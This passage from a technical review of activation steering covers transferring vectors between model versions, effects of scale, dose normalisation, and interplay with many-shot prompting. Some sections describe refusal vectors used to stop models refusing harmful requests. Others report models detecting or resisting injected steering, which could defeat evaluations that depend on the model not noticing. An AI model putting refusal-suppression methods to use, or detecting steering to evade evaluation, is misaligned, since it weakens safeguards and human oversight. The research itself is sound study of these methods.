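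Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted such a map between those two Gemma models using ten million tokens of text. (Their formula adds the constant to the translated vector, although, going by the algebra, it should probably be left out.) On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, they steered the 9-billion-weight model with its own vector and then with one translated from the smaller model. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that steering was meant to promote. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the task.

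These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a translated vector that did nothing could also produce a high correlation. Suppose the unsteered model's preferences on three questions are −2, 0 and 3, and its own vector raises each by 1, to −1, 1 and 4. A translated vector with no effect would leave them at −2, 0 and 3, which still correlate perfectly with −1, 1 and 4. Bello and colleagues also report small squared differences between the two sets of preferences, but this is reassuring only if steering changed the preferences by much more than that.

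Their refusal test is more direct. They built a vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests and used it to stop the models from refusing harmful ones. They report that translated vectors had the same effect as the models' own, whether they were translated from the smaller model or the larger one. But they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. If half the responses were refusals, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of effect.

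### Behaviors that translate badly

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared translated vectors with native ones more directly. They built vectors that make a model answer in a given language and translated them in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language, and the unsteered models almost never answered in the target language. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language.

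| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

On the smaller model, the translated vectors worked nearly as well as the model's own vectors for German and French but almost never produced Hungarian or Latvian. Chen and colleagues found that vectors for languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. This is probably because they fitted the map on mostly English web pages, so it could have a low average error and still get the directions for Latvian wrong. Including more text in the target language might help, but they didn't test this.

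Chen and colleagues also got weaker results with vectors for following format instructions. These vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt, which follows special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The text used to fit the map had no such markers, so they suspect that the map handled those activations poorly. Fitting the map on chats would probably work better for translating vectors between chat models. Bello and colleagues did this for their instruction-tuned models, using chat data for a third of the text.

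The choice of layers may also cause a transfer to fail. Chen and colleagues matched layer 20 of the smaller model with layer 33 of the larger one because their activations were the most strongly related. Bello and colleagues used layer 20 in both, although the larger model has many more layers. They suggest predicting each layer of the new model from all the layers of the old one, but did not try this because they thought it would take too much computation. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tests linking many layers at once, using refusal vectors for Llama and Qwen models.

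### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

A translated direction may still detect a concept in the new model without steering that model well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared detection and steering on models from three different companies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A probe is a direction w used to detect whether a text is true or positive by calculating the score wᵀh from the model's state h.

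The two uses need different translations. A steering vector goes forward through the map, as above. To use an old probe on a new model, one has to map the new model's state back to the old coordinates first. If M is the matrix for that reverse map, the score is

wᵀ(M h_new) = (Mᵀw)ᵀ h_new

apart from a constant. The translated probe is therefore Mᵀw.

Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the new model's own probes. In 11 of 12 comparisons, translated steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for how much a direction must keep to count as shared. The difference is therefore fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. An old direction that still detects a concept after an update may not still steer the model.

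Sadeghi and Becker's measurements also show why a steering strength can't simply be copied. Among texts with the same label, the variance of each coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Gemma's standard deviation is therefore roughly 700 times Llama's, so a push that would overwhelm Llama could have no noticeable effect on Gemma. They scale each push to the length of the current state. They also compare vectors at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that a vector can't look better just because it disturbs the model more. The same procedure would allow a fair comparison between an old vector and a rebuilt one.

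### When rebuilding fails

Running the old method on the new model gives a vector in the new model's coordinates, but not necessarily a good one. Chen and colleagues' method got Gemma 2 2B to answer in French 83% of the time, but Gemma 2 9B only 9% of the time. The 2B model's vector raised the 9B model's rate to 69%, so the 9B model could be steered into French and its own vector was at fault. If they had tested only that vector, they might have concluded that the model was hard to steer. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same pattern.

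A value of T above 1 is therefore possible, and may say more about a badly built native vector than about a good translation.

Other steering methods have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (2025) re-tested three on up to 36 models from 14 families. One, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of early and late layers to make answers more factual. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, take activations from a prompt with solved examples and use them to make the model do the task without examples. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The original studies used only a handful of models, so success on one version is weak evidence that the same method will work on the next.

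### What to reuse after an update

If the new version was made by further post-training the old one, it makes sense to try the old vector first. It takes little effort to compare the new version's scores with no vector, the old vector and a rebuilt one.

After a new pretraining run or a change of size, the old vector is unlikely to be useful without translation. For most vectors, rebuilding the vector on the new model from the old contrasting prompts takes much less data and computing than translating it. Bello and colleagues used 256 requests to build their refusal vector, but needed ten million tokens and over three hours of computing to fit a typical map for translating vectors between models. Translation also requires access to both models.

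Translation makes more sense for interventions that take a lot of computation to build. Chen and colleagues translated a sparse autoencoder from Pythia-70m to the larger Pythia-160m and used it as the starting point for training a new one. Fitting the map took about 1% of the computation needed to train an autoencoder from scratch, and starting from the translated one saved 30% to 50% of the total. Translation might also suit vectors trained by reinforcement learning, like those of Sinii and colleagues, though nobody in these studies tried it. A translated vector is also worth trying when a rebuilt one fails, as with French.

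None of these studies follows one commercial model through its releases. They compare base models with assistants, small models with large ones, separate training runs, or models from different companies. None tests the most common kind of update, in which a new assistant replaces an older one built on the same pretrained model. Developers of closed models could test this by running their old vectors on each new release, but outside researchers would need a series of open-weight assistants with a known training history.

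## Are more capable models harder to steer?

Nobody has shown that more capable models are harder to steer. When researchers built new steering vectors for each model, steering weakened with model size in one study, strengthened in another and showed no clear trend in a third. These results are hard to compare because the studies tested different behaviors, and a given steering strength can be a much larger push in one model than in another. Some large models can recover from steering partway through an answer or report that a vector is present, but they do so unreliably, and neither ability necessarily makes useful steering fail.

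These studies mostly compare models of different sizes, but size is only a rough guide to capability. A newer model with 8 billion parameters can outperform an older one with 13 billion.

### Three studies of steering and size

The evidence for a decline comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They built CAA vectors for refusal in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each test question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and offered a refusal and a compliant reply as answers. The researchers added the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much it changed the model's choice. The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew, and they fitted this curve to it:

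y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of weights in billions. The curve gives an effect of about 21 percentage points at 7 billion weights, 9 at 13 billion and 8 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models, even though the largest model has about five times as many weights as the middle one.

The curve has three adjustable numbers and there are only three models, so the data can't test it. It could perfectly fit almost any three values that fall and then level off. The curve also can't hold for small models, since it predicts a change of more than 100 points for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion weights.

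Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the layer where it enters. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Another possible factor is that chat models already refuse most harmful requests, so a vector that promotes refusal can't add much. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it.

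*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite trend in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 out of 23 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average increase in the probability of the target word rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Both the number of steerable concepts and Billa's main predictor of steerability levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Four extra concepts is a small difference, though. Even if the largest model gained four concepts and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

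Billa also offers an explanation of why some concepts are steerable. Let C be the calculation that turns a model's final state into a score for every possible next token. If C is roughly linear, adding a direction d to a state h gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The vector should therefore work if C(d) gives a high score to the wanted token. To predict whether steering would work for a concept, Billa applied C to the states at earlier layers and counted how often the right answer ranked first. Concepts that did well on this measure, such as which continent a place is on, were easy to steer. Concepts related to odd and even numbers did badly and hardly responded to steering. Across 24 concepts, the correlation between this measure and the effect of steering ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across models.

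The average score on this measure rose from 0.055 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.118 for the largest. The larger models were probably easier to steer because they had learned more of the concepts in a form that a simple vector could use.

This wouldn't help with refusal in Llama 2, because Meta had trained all three chat models to refuse. The two size comparisons also don't overlap, since the largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion weights and the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion. Perhaps a concept becomes easier to steer while a model is still learning it and harder in much larger models, but neither comparison covers enough sizes to tell. The RePS vectors discussed earlier scored higher on Gemma 2 9B than on Gemma 2 2B, so steering doesn't always get weaker above 7 billion weights.

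How well steering works may depend more on the behavior being steered than on the model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the data used to build a vector often explain its success better than the choice of model. In its own tests, steering tended to work better across model families when the activations for the positive and negative examples were clearly separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors that help on average often do nothing on some examples and make others worse.

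### Giving each model the same dose

As the last section showed, the same α can produce a much larger push, relative to the state, in one model than in another. Suppose the state h has a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, and the steering vector has a length of 10 in both. With α = 1, the push is 20% of the state's length in the first model but only 5% in the second. The second model may then look harder to steer only because its relative push was smaller.

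One solution, which Sadeghi and Becker also used, is to set the push as a fraction c of the state's length. If ‖h‖ is the length of the state and d is the steering direction, the new state is

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Dividing d by its length gives it a length of 1, so the strength is α = c‖h‖. With c = 0.2, the push has a length of 10 in the first model and 40 in the second.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used this method on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. In their most detailed comparison, of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the uncorrected vector was 12% to 27% as long as the state, with no consistent relationship to model size. A fixed α therefore gave some models more than twice the dose of others.

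They built vectors for 24 concepts and paired each with a control concept, such as Paris with Tokyo. The effect of the Paris vector was the change in

log P(Paris words) − log P(Tokyo words)

on neutral prompts. An increase of 0.7 doubles the probability of the Paris words relative to the Tokyo words.

The layer and strength also have to suit each model. As the strength c increased, the effect rose to a peak and then fell, because strong steering degraded the model's predictions in general. To avoid favoring settings that did well by luck, Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on three quarters of the concepts, tested those settings on the remaining quarter, and rotated the quarters until every concept had a score.

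The table compares this with steering every model at a fixed setting, two thirds of the way through its layers with c = 1. A concept passed if its own vector favored its words, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts passed, fixed setting | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts passed, chosen setting | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
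| Average effect, chosen setting | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them. Someone who used only the fixed setting might wrongly conclude that steering breaks down in larger models. Wu and colleagues caution against comparing the first two rows point by point because the rows come from different procedures. The best layer also depends on the behavior. Ali and colleagues found refusal vectors worked best about 40% of the way through Llama 2.

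With the chosen settings, the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). There are about 4.5 doublings between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, so the total change is +1.4, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.3. The average effect is about 12, so taken at face value, the interval covers a range from a slight decline to a moderate rise.

But Wu and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models, so it only shows how the slope might have differed with other concepts, not with other models. The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, and their effects vary irregularly from one size to the next. A standard regression that treats the five averages in the table as five data points gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling. That range includes a complete loss of the effect by 14 billion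 weights, so five models are too few to answer the question.

A second analysis by Wu and colleagues also suggests that the narrow interval understates the uncertainty. It used three test prompts per concept instead of six and found the same slope, but with an interval of −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute the extra width to having fewer prompts, but halving the number of prompts would normally widen an interval by no more than about 40%, and this one is eight times as wide.

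The dose correction also doesn't explain the decline in Llama 2, because in Wu and colleagues' tests the uncorrected method made larger models look easier to steer, not harder. That apparent rise depended on the combination of a raw dose, a fixed layer and strength, and a measure that looked only at the first token. Correcting any one of these removed the significant trend. Ali and colleagues also did not scale their dose to the length of the state, and they suggest stronger vectors for large models as future work. Repeating their test at several values of c could show whether Llama 2 70B resists steering or just needs a stronger vector.

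Wu and colleagues' results for the largest models don't rule out a decline in effect. The table shows the average effect in the four families where they tested both a model above 14 billion weights and a smaller one from the same or a nearby generation.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
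| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |

The effect is smaller on the larger model in three of the four pairs. However, Wu and colleagues tried fewer layers and strengths on the larger models, so they may have missed the best settings. They conclude only that steering still works at these sizes. They also ran the larger models with less precise weights to save memory, but this probably made little difference because Qwen3 32B gave similar results at two levels of precision.

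Training can change how well a steering vector works even when the model's size stays the same. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same architecture. A cognitive-bias direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning counterpart, so an update that adds reasoning could weaken steering.

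### The same vector in an agent

Developers often change how they use a model when they update it. For example, they might replace a chat model with a new version that works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results over many steps. The agent's input includes tool descriptions and earlier results, so the model's internal states differ from those in a short chat. This difference can raise or lower the steering strength needed for the intended effect, even with the same model and the same vector.

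Suppose a vector changes 60% of a model's responses in chat but only 30% in an agent at the same strength. Doubling the strength in the agent might restore the 60%, or the vector might be unable to change more than 30% of the agent's responses at any strength. Testing at only one strength isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and only the first is easy to fix.

The comparison may even reverse at a lower strength, where the same vector might change 10% of responses in chat and 15% in the agent, making the agent look easier to steer. It is therefore safer to test several strengths in both settings, up to the point where the text becomes incoherent, and compare the strengths that produce the same effect. Scaling the push to the length of the state may help, but Wu and colleagues note that equal relative pushes don't necessarily have equal effects on behavior.

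To isolate the effect of the update itself, one also has to test both versions in the same setting.

### Recovery partway through an answer

A steered model sometimes abandons an answer that has gone wrong and starts again while the steering vector is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The models answered 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while being steered at every generated token with a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the request.

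They matched the effect of steering across models, rather than its relative strength. For each feature, they looked for the strength at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and checked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if the model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

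In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the restarts.

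This doesn't show that larger models are better at recovering. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training, and only one of their models is much larger than the rest. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%. Steering earlier may have given the 70B model more opportunity to counteract the intervention. And they counted only explicit restarts as recovery, so they would have missed a smaller model that drifted back to the topic without saying so.

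The model may simply be reacting to what it has written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, depending on how much of the answer it received, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. A model can therefore restart without detecting the vector, and the active vector makes it harder for the model to correct itself successfully.

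It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate relevance score, it averaged 8.7 when it started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued a passage of on-topic text, and 54.5 in the text it wrote after correcting itself. Having relevant text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5, but the rest could come from the wording of the correction, an internal process that counters the steering vector, or both.

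When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the model tried to correct itself more often but was no better at it. The increase was larger in larger models. A new version that follows such instructions more closely could therefore undo more of the steering, even if its internal response to the vector is the same.

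These results are only a weak warning for someone using steering to improve a model. The experiment used steering irrelevant to the task, and a passage about body positions is obviously out of place in an explanation of probability. A vector that makes an answer more honest or more cautious can do so without taking it off-topic, so the model might never have a reason to restart. McKenzie and colleagues list safety-related steering as an open question. They also did not test reasoning models, which often correct themselves without any steering and might recover more often.

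### Models that report a vector

Some models can also report that a vector is present before it has visibly affected their answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. The injected vectors represented words such as "dust" and "poetry". A response counted as successful only if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and reported an injected thought before naming the word. A model that named the word first might have inferred the injection from its own text.

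Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where no vector was added. Lindsey also added the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. It did not say yes more often, so the vectors weren't just making it more agreeable.

The two Opus models were the most capable in the test, but performance among the other Claude models did not rise consistently with capability. Models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance, which suggests that post-training matters.

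*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found stronger evidence of this in newer open-weight models. It tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of training. The model often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, both after pretraining and after further training on examples of good answers. These false claims fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones, and the model still made some correct detections. A developer could therefore change how well a model detects steering by redoing its post-training, without changing its size or pretraining.

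The same study suggests that ordinary tests can underestimate this ability. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injected vectors at a moderate strength. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from its activations, it detected 63.8%, while false claims of detection rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training had probably hidden the ability by teaching the model to deny having thoughts.

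It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts and found that they often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong concept, frequently apples. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and two larger open models. It also discusses a critique of such results, in which models could not reliably tell a change in their activations from a matched change in their input. Models may notice only that something is unusual, but even that could affect a test that relies on the model not noticing the steering, such as one that uses a vector to make a model less aware that it is being evaluated.

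Models can learn to detect steering without becoming better at resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms on unsteered text. But on a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before this training.

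## How do many examples in the context change the gain from steering?

A handful of solved examples in the prompt can increase the gain from steering, and a few hundred can remove it, even if the vector's effect inside the model stays the same. This follows from a simple formula that predicts the behavior of several open-weight models well, although mostly on yes-or-no questions. Some models learn more from each example than others, so a vector and a set of examples that worked well together on the old version of a model may make each other redundant on the new one.

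### What many-shot prompting adds

A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, limits how many examples a prompt can hold. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020. By 2024, GPT-4o could take 128,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, according to *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, and 5,390 labelled messages filled a window of 128,000 tokens. GPT-3's window would have held about 85 of those messages.

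Examples with worked reasoning take up more space than examples with only a label. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that one worked geometry problem can be 30 times as long as a labelled bank message, so even a long prompt usually holds at most a few hundred worked examples.

Agarwal and colleagues began the systematic study of many-shot prompting in 2024. According to *AdapShot* (2026), they found that hundreds of examples improved results substantially, and they also looked for ways to rely less on examples labelled by people. In the multimodal study, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of the number of examples on 9 of 10 datasets, while GPT-4o improved less steadily.

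More recent results show that the first few examples often provide most of the gain. The table gives Upasani and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
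| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German translation | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

The four examples probably raised the model's score from 39% to 94% by showing it what form of answer the marking program would accept, since the program required an exact match. Four examples can't teach a model enough science to produce a gain that large.

Sorting bank messages is different because the model has to learn how the bank distinguishes 77 similar categories. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving until the prompt held several thousand randomly chosen examples, and it scored 82.3% with 5,390. But it scored 83.4% with only 77 examples when the researchers picked the one in each category most similar to the message being sorted. Most of the 5,390 examples were therefore unnecessary for any one message, though picking the right 77 requires a new search for each message.

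### How examples and steering add up

Examples and steering vectors can both push a model towards the same behavior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for their joint effect. If p is the probability that the model shows the behavior, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The formula is

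log[p/(1 − p)] = b + aα + γN^k

Here α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b gives the model's tendency to show the behavior with neither, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and k describe how much the model learns from examples. (Bigelow and colleagues write m for the strength and 1 − α for the exponent k.)

Bigelow and colleagues base their reasoning on Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. They treat the model as if it were judging whether the situation calls for the behavior. The examples in the context are the evidence, and steering changes the prior log-odds.

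The steering term is proportional to α if the model represents the behavior as a direction. Suppose one can read the log-odds from the internal state h as w·h + c, for some direction w and constant c. Adding a steering vector d at strength α changes them to

w·(h + αd) + c = (w·h + c) + α(w·d)

The increase, α(w·d), doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt. The constant a in the formula is w·d.

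The examples term grows more slowly than the number of examples, N, because later examples mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. If the nth example adds A/n^(1−k), the total after N examples is approximately (A/k)·N^k. Earlier studies found this kind of diminishing return, and Bigelow and colleagues built it into the formula.

### A worked example

The calculation uses invented constants, b = −3, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, and a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds. Without steering, the log-odds are −3 + 0.5·√N, so the first example adds 0.5 and the hundredth adds only about 0.025. The last column shows the same calculation for a model that learns twice as much from each example (γ = 1).

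| Examples | Without steering | With steering | Gain (points) | Gain if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38 | 46 |
| 16 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 | 22 |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38 | 4 |
| 100 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 99.91% | 99.99% | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in every row, but the gain in percentage points rises from 22 to 46 and then falls almost to zero. A change in log-odds moves the probability most when the probability is near 50%. With no examples, the probability of the behavior is so low that it stays well below 50% even with steering. With 400 examples, the model shows the behavior almost every time even without steering. This is the scale problem described earlier, except that the examples, rather than the update, change the starting probability.

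The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behavior becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(b + aα)/γ]^(1/k)

With these constants, N* is 36 without steering and 4 with it. The number of examples the vector can replace depends on how many the prompt already has. Steering has the same effect as adding 16 examples to a prompt with none, or 64 more to a prompt that already has 36.

### What happens when a model learns more from each example

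Doubling γ has the same effect here as using four times as many examples, so the gain from steering peaks at 4 examples instead of 16. Suppose γ is 0.5 in the old version and 1 in the new one, with everything else unchanged. The gain then grows from 38 points to 46 with 4 examples in the prompt, but falls from 38 to 4 with 36 examples. It falls because the 36 examples now produce nearly all of the effect on their own and leave little for steering to add, though someone who sees the drop may think the vector is broken.

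Removing the examples distinguishes these cases. If the vector still works, the gain with no examples will still be 22 points. If the vector is broken, a is close to zero, and so is the gain with any number of examples. Testing both versions at several values of N is more informative than testing only the prompt in use.

An update can also change b. If the new version shows the behavior half the time by default, b is 0 and the gain with no examples rises from 22 points to 38. If it shows the behavior 95% of the time, b is about 3 and the gain falls to 4 points. Better default behavior can thus make the same vector look more or less useful, depending on where the old version started.

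There is some evidence that larger models learn more from each example. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B adopted the target behavior after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. In Upasani and colleagues' bank test, Llama 3.3 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B with few examples, but the smaller model caught up as the prompt grew. Neither result comes from an ordinary update, since the models differ nearly ninefold in size.

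### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The examples in the prompt were similar questions with the answers a particular character would give, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers used 0 to 128 examples and CAA vectors at 33 strengths. For each combination, they averaged the model's answer probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples.

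They then fitted the four constants for each set of questions, leaving out some steering strengths, and predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.97 or 0.98 on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. For N*, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.91 to 0.97 on the three smaller models.

The formula worked somewhat less well (0.87) for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. It worked well (0.96) on a task from Agarwal and colleagues, in which the examples swap the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model needed many more examples to learn the swapped meanings than to adopt a character.

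These correlations are a weaker test of the formula than they seem. The strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart, so the formula usually had to fill in a small gap between results it had already been fitted to, which many smooth curves could do. A harder test would be to fit the constants using only short prompts and unsteered long ones, and then predict the effect of steering with 100 examples.

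The formula holds only for moderate steering, up to a strength of 3 on three of the question sets and 1.5 on the other two. At higher strengths, the model's answers moved towards an even split between yes and no, even with long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

A more important limitation is that the formula describes average behavior, which it fitted better than it fitted the raw data. An earlier study of individual questions suggests why. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how CAA vectors changed the log-odds between two answers on 36 sets of questions, using Llama 2 7B. Steering made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

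Such differences can change the gain even if the average shift stays the same. Suppose the unsteered probability is 50% on every question, and steering adds 3.5 to the log-odds on two thirds of them and subtracts 1 on the rest. The average shift is 2, but the gain is 24 percentage points, compared with 38 if steering added 2 on every question. An update that made a vector's effect less consistent across questions could therefore reduce the gain without changing the average shift in log-odds.

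Including examples in the prompts used to build the steering vector doesn't seem to help. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt, some with five examples, and none was clearly better. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors built with examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length built without them.

For open-ended text, the best evidence comes from *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which used steering to generate training data in languages with little written text. Steering often improved the results a lot when the prompt had no examples, but usually helped less when it had a few. The researchers suggest this is because the examples had already moved the output towards human writing. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B were exceptions, and appeared to benefit from combining steering with examples.

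Both patterns fit the formula, because a few examples can increase the gain from steering in a model that starts far below 50% and reduce it in one that starts above 50%. But because the formula can fit either pattern, the results support it only weakly. The study measured the quality of the generated data with F1 scores, which aren't probabilities of a behavior, so we can't place each model on the curve and check whether the formula holds.

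### Steering that changes how a model uses examples

A steering vector can also help a model make better use of the examples. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026), the prompt contained six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. Accuracy is lower with English examples than with examples in the question's language. To reduce this loss in accuracy, Kirtane and Huang used a mean-difference vector built from the same questions and answers in both languages.

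Adding the vector only to the tokens of the examples worked best on average among the prompt positions tested. The table shows average accuracy with English examples, with steered English examples, and with examples in the question's language.

| Model and test | English | English, steered | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math (MGSM) | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inference (XNLI) | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
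| Qwen2.5 7B, math | 69.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, inference | 74.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, math | 81.6% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, inference | 72.7% | 74.7% | 76.5% |

Repeating the Llama math test with three random choices of examples gave an average gain from steering of 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.8. Some of this gain may have little to do with language, because random vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way, raised the score by 1.4 points in the main test, compared with 4.9 for the right language's vector.

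A steering vector applied only to the examples in the context has no effect when there are no examples. The additive formula predicts an effect even then, so it doesn't describe this kind of steering. The gain must start at zero and grow, at least at first, as examples are added. Kirtane and Huang always used six examples in their main tests, so we don't know how far the gain grows or whether it later shrinks.

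An update could reduce this gain by making the model better at applying English examples to other languages without steering. Comparing the two Qwen models gives little sign of that. On math, the 14-billion-parameter model had a much higher baseline than the 7-billion-parameter one, but steering added almost as many points (2.7 compared with 2.9).

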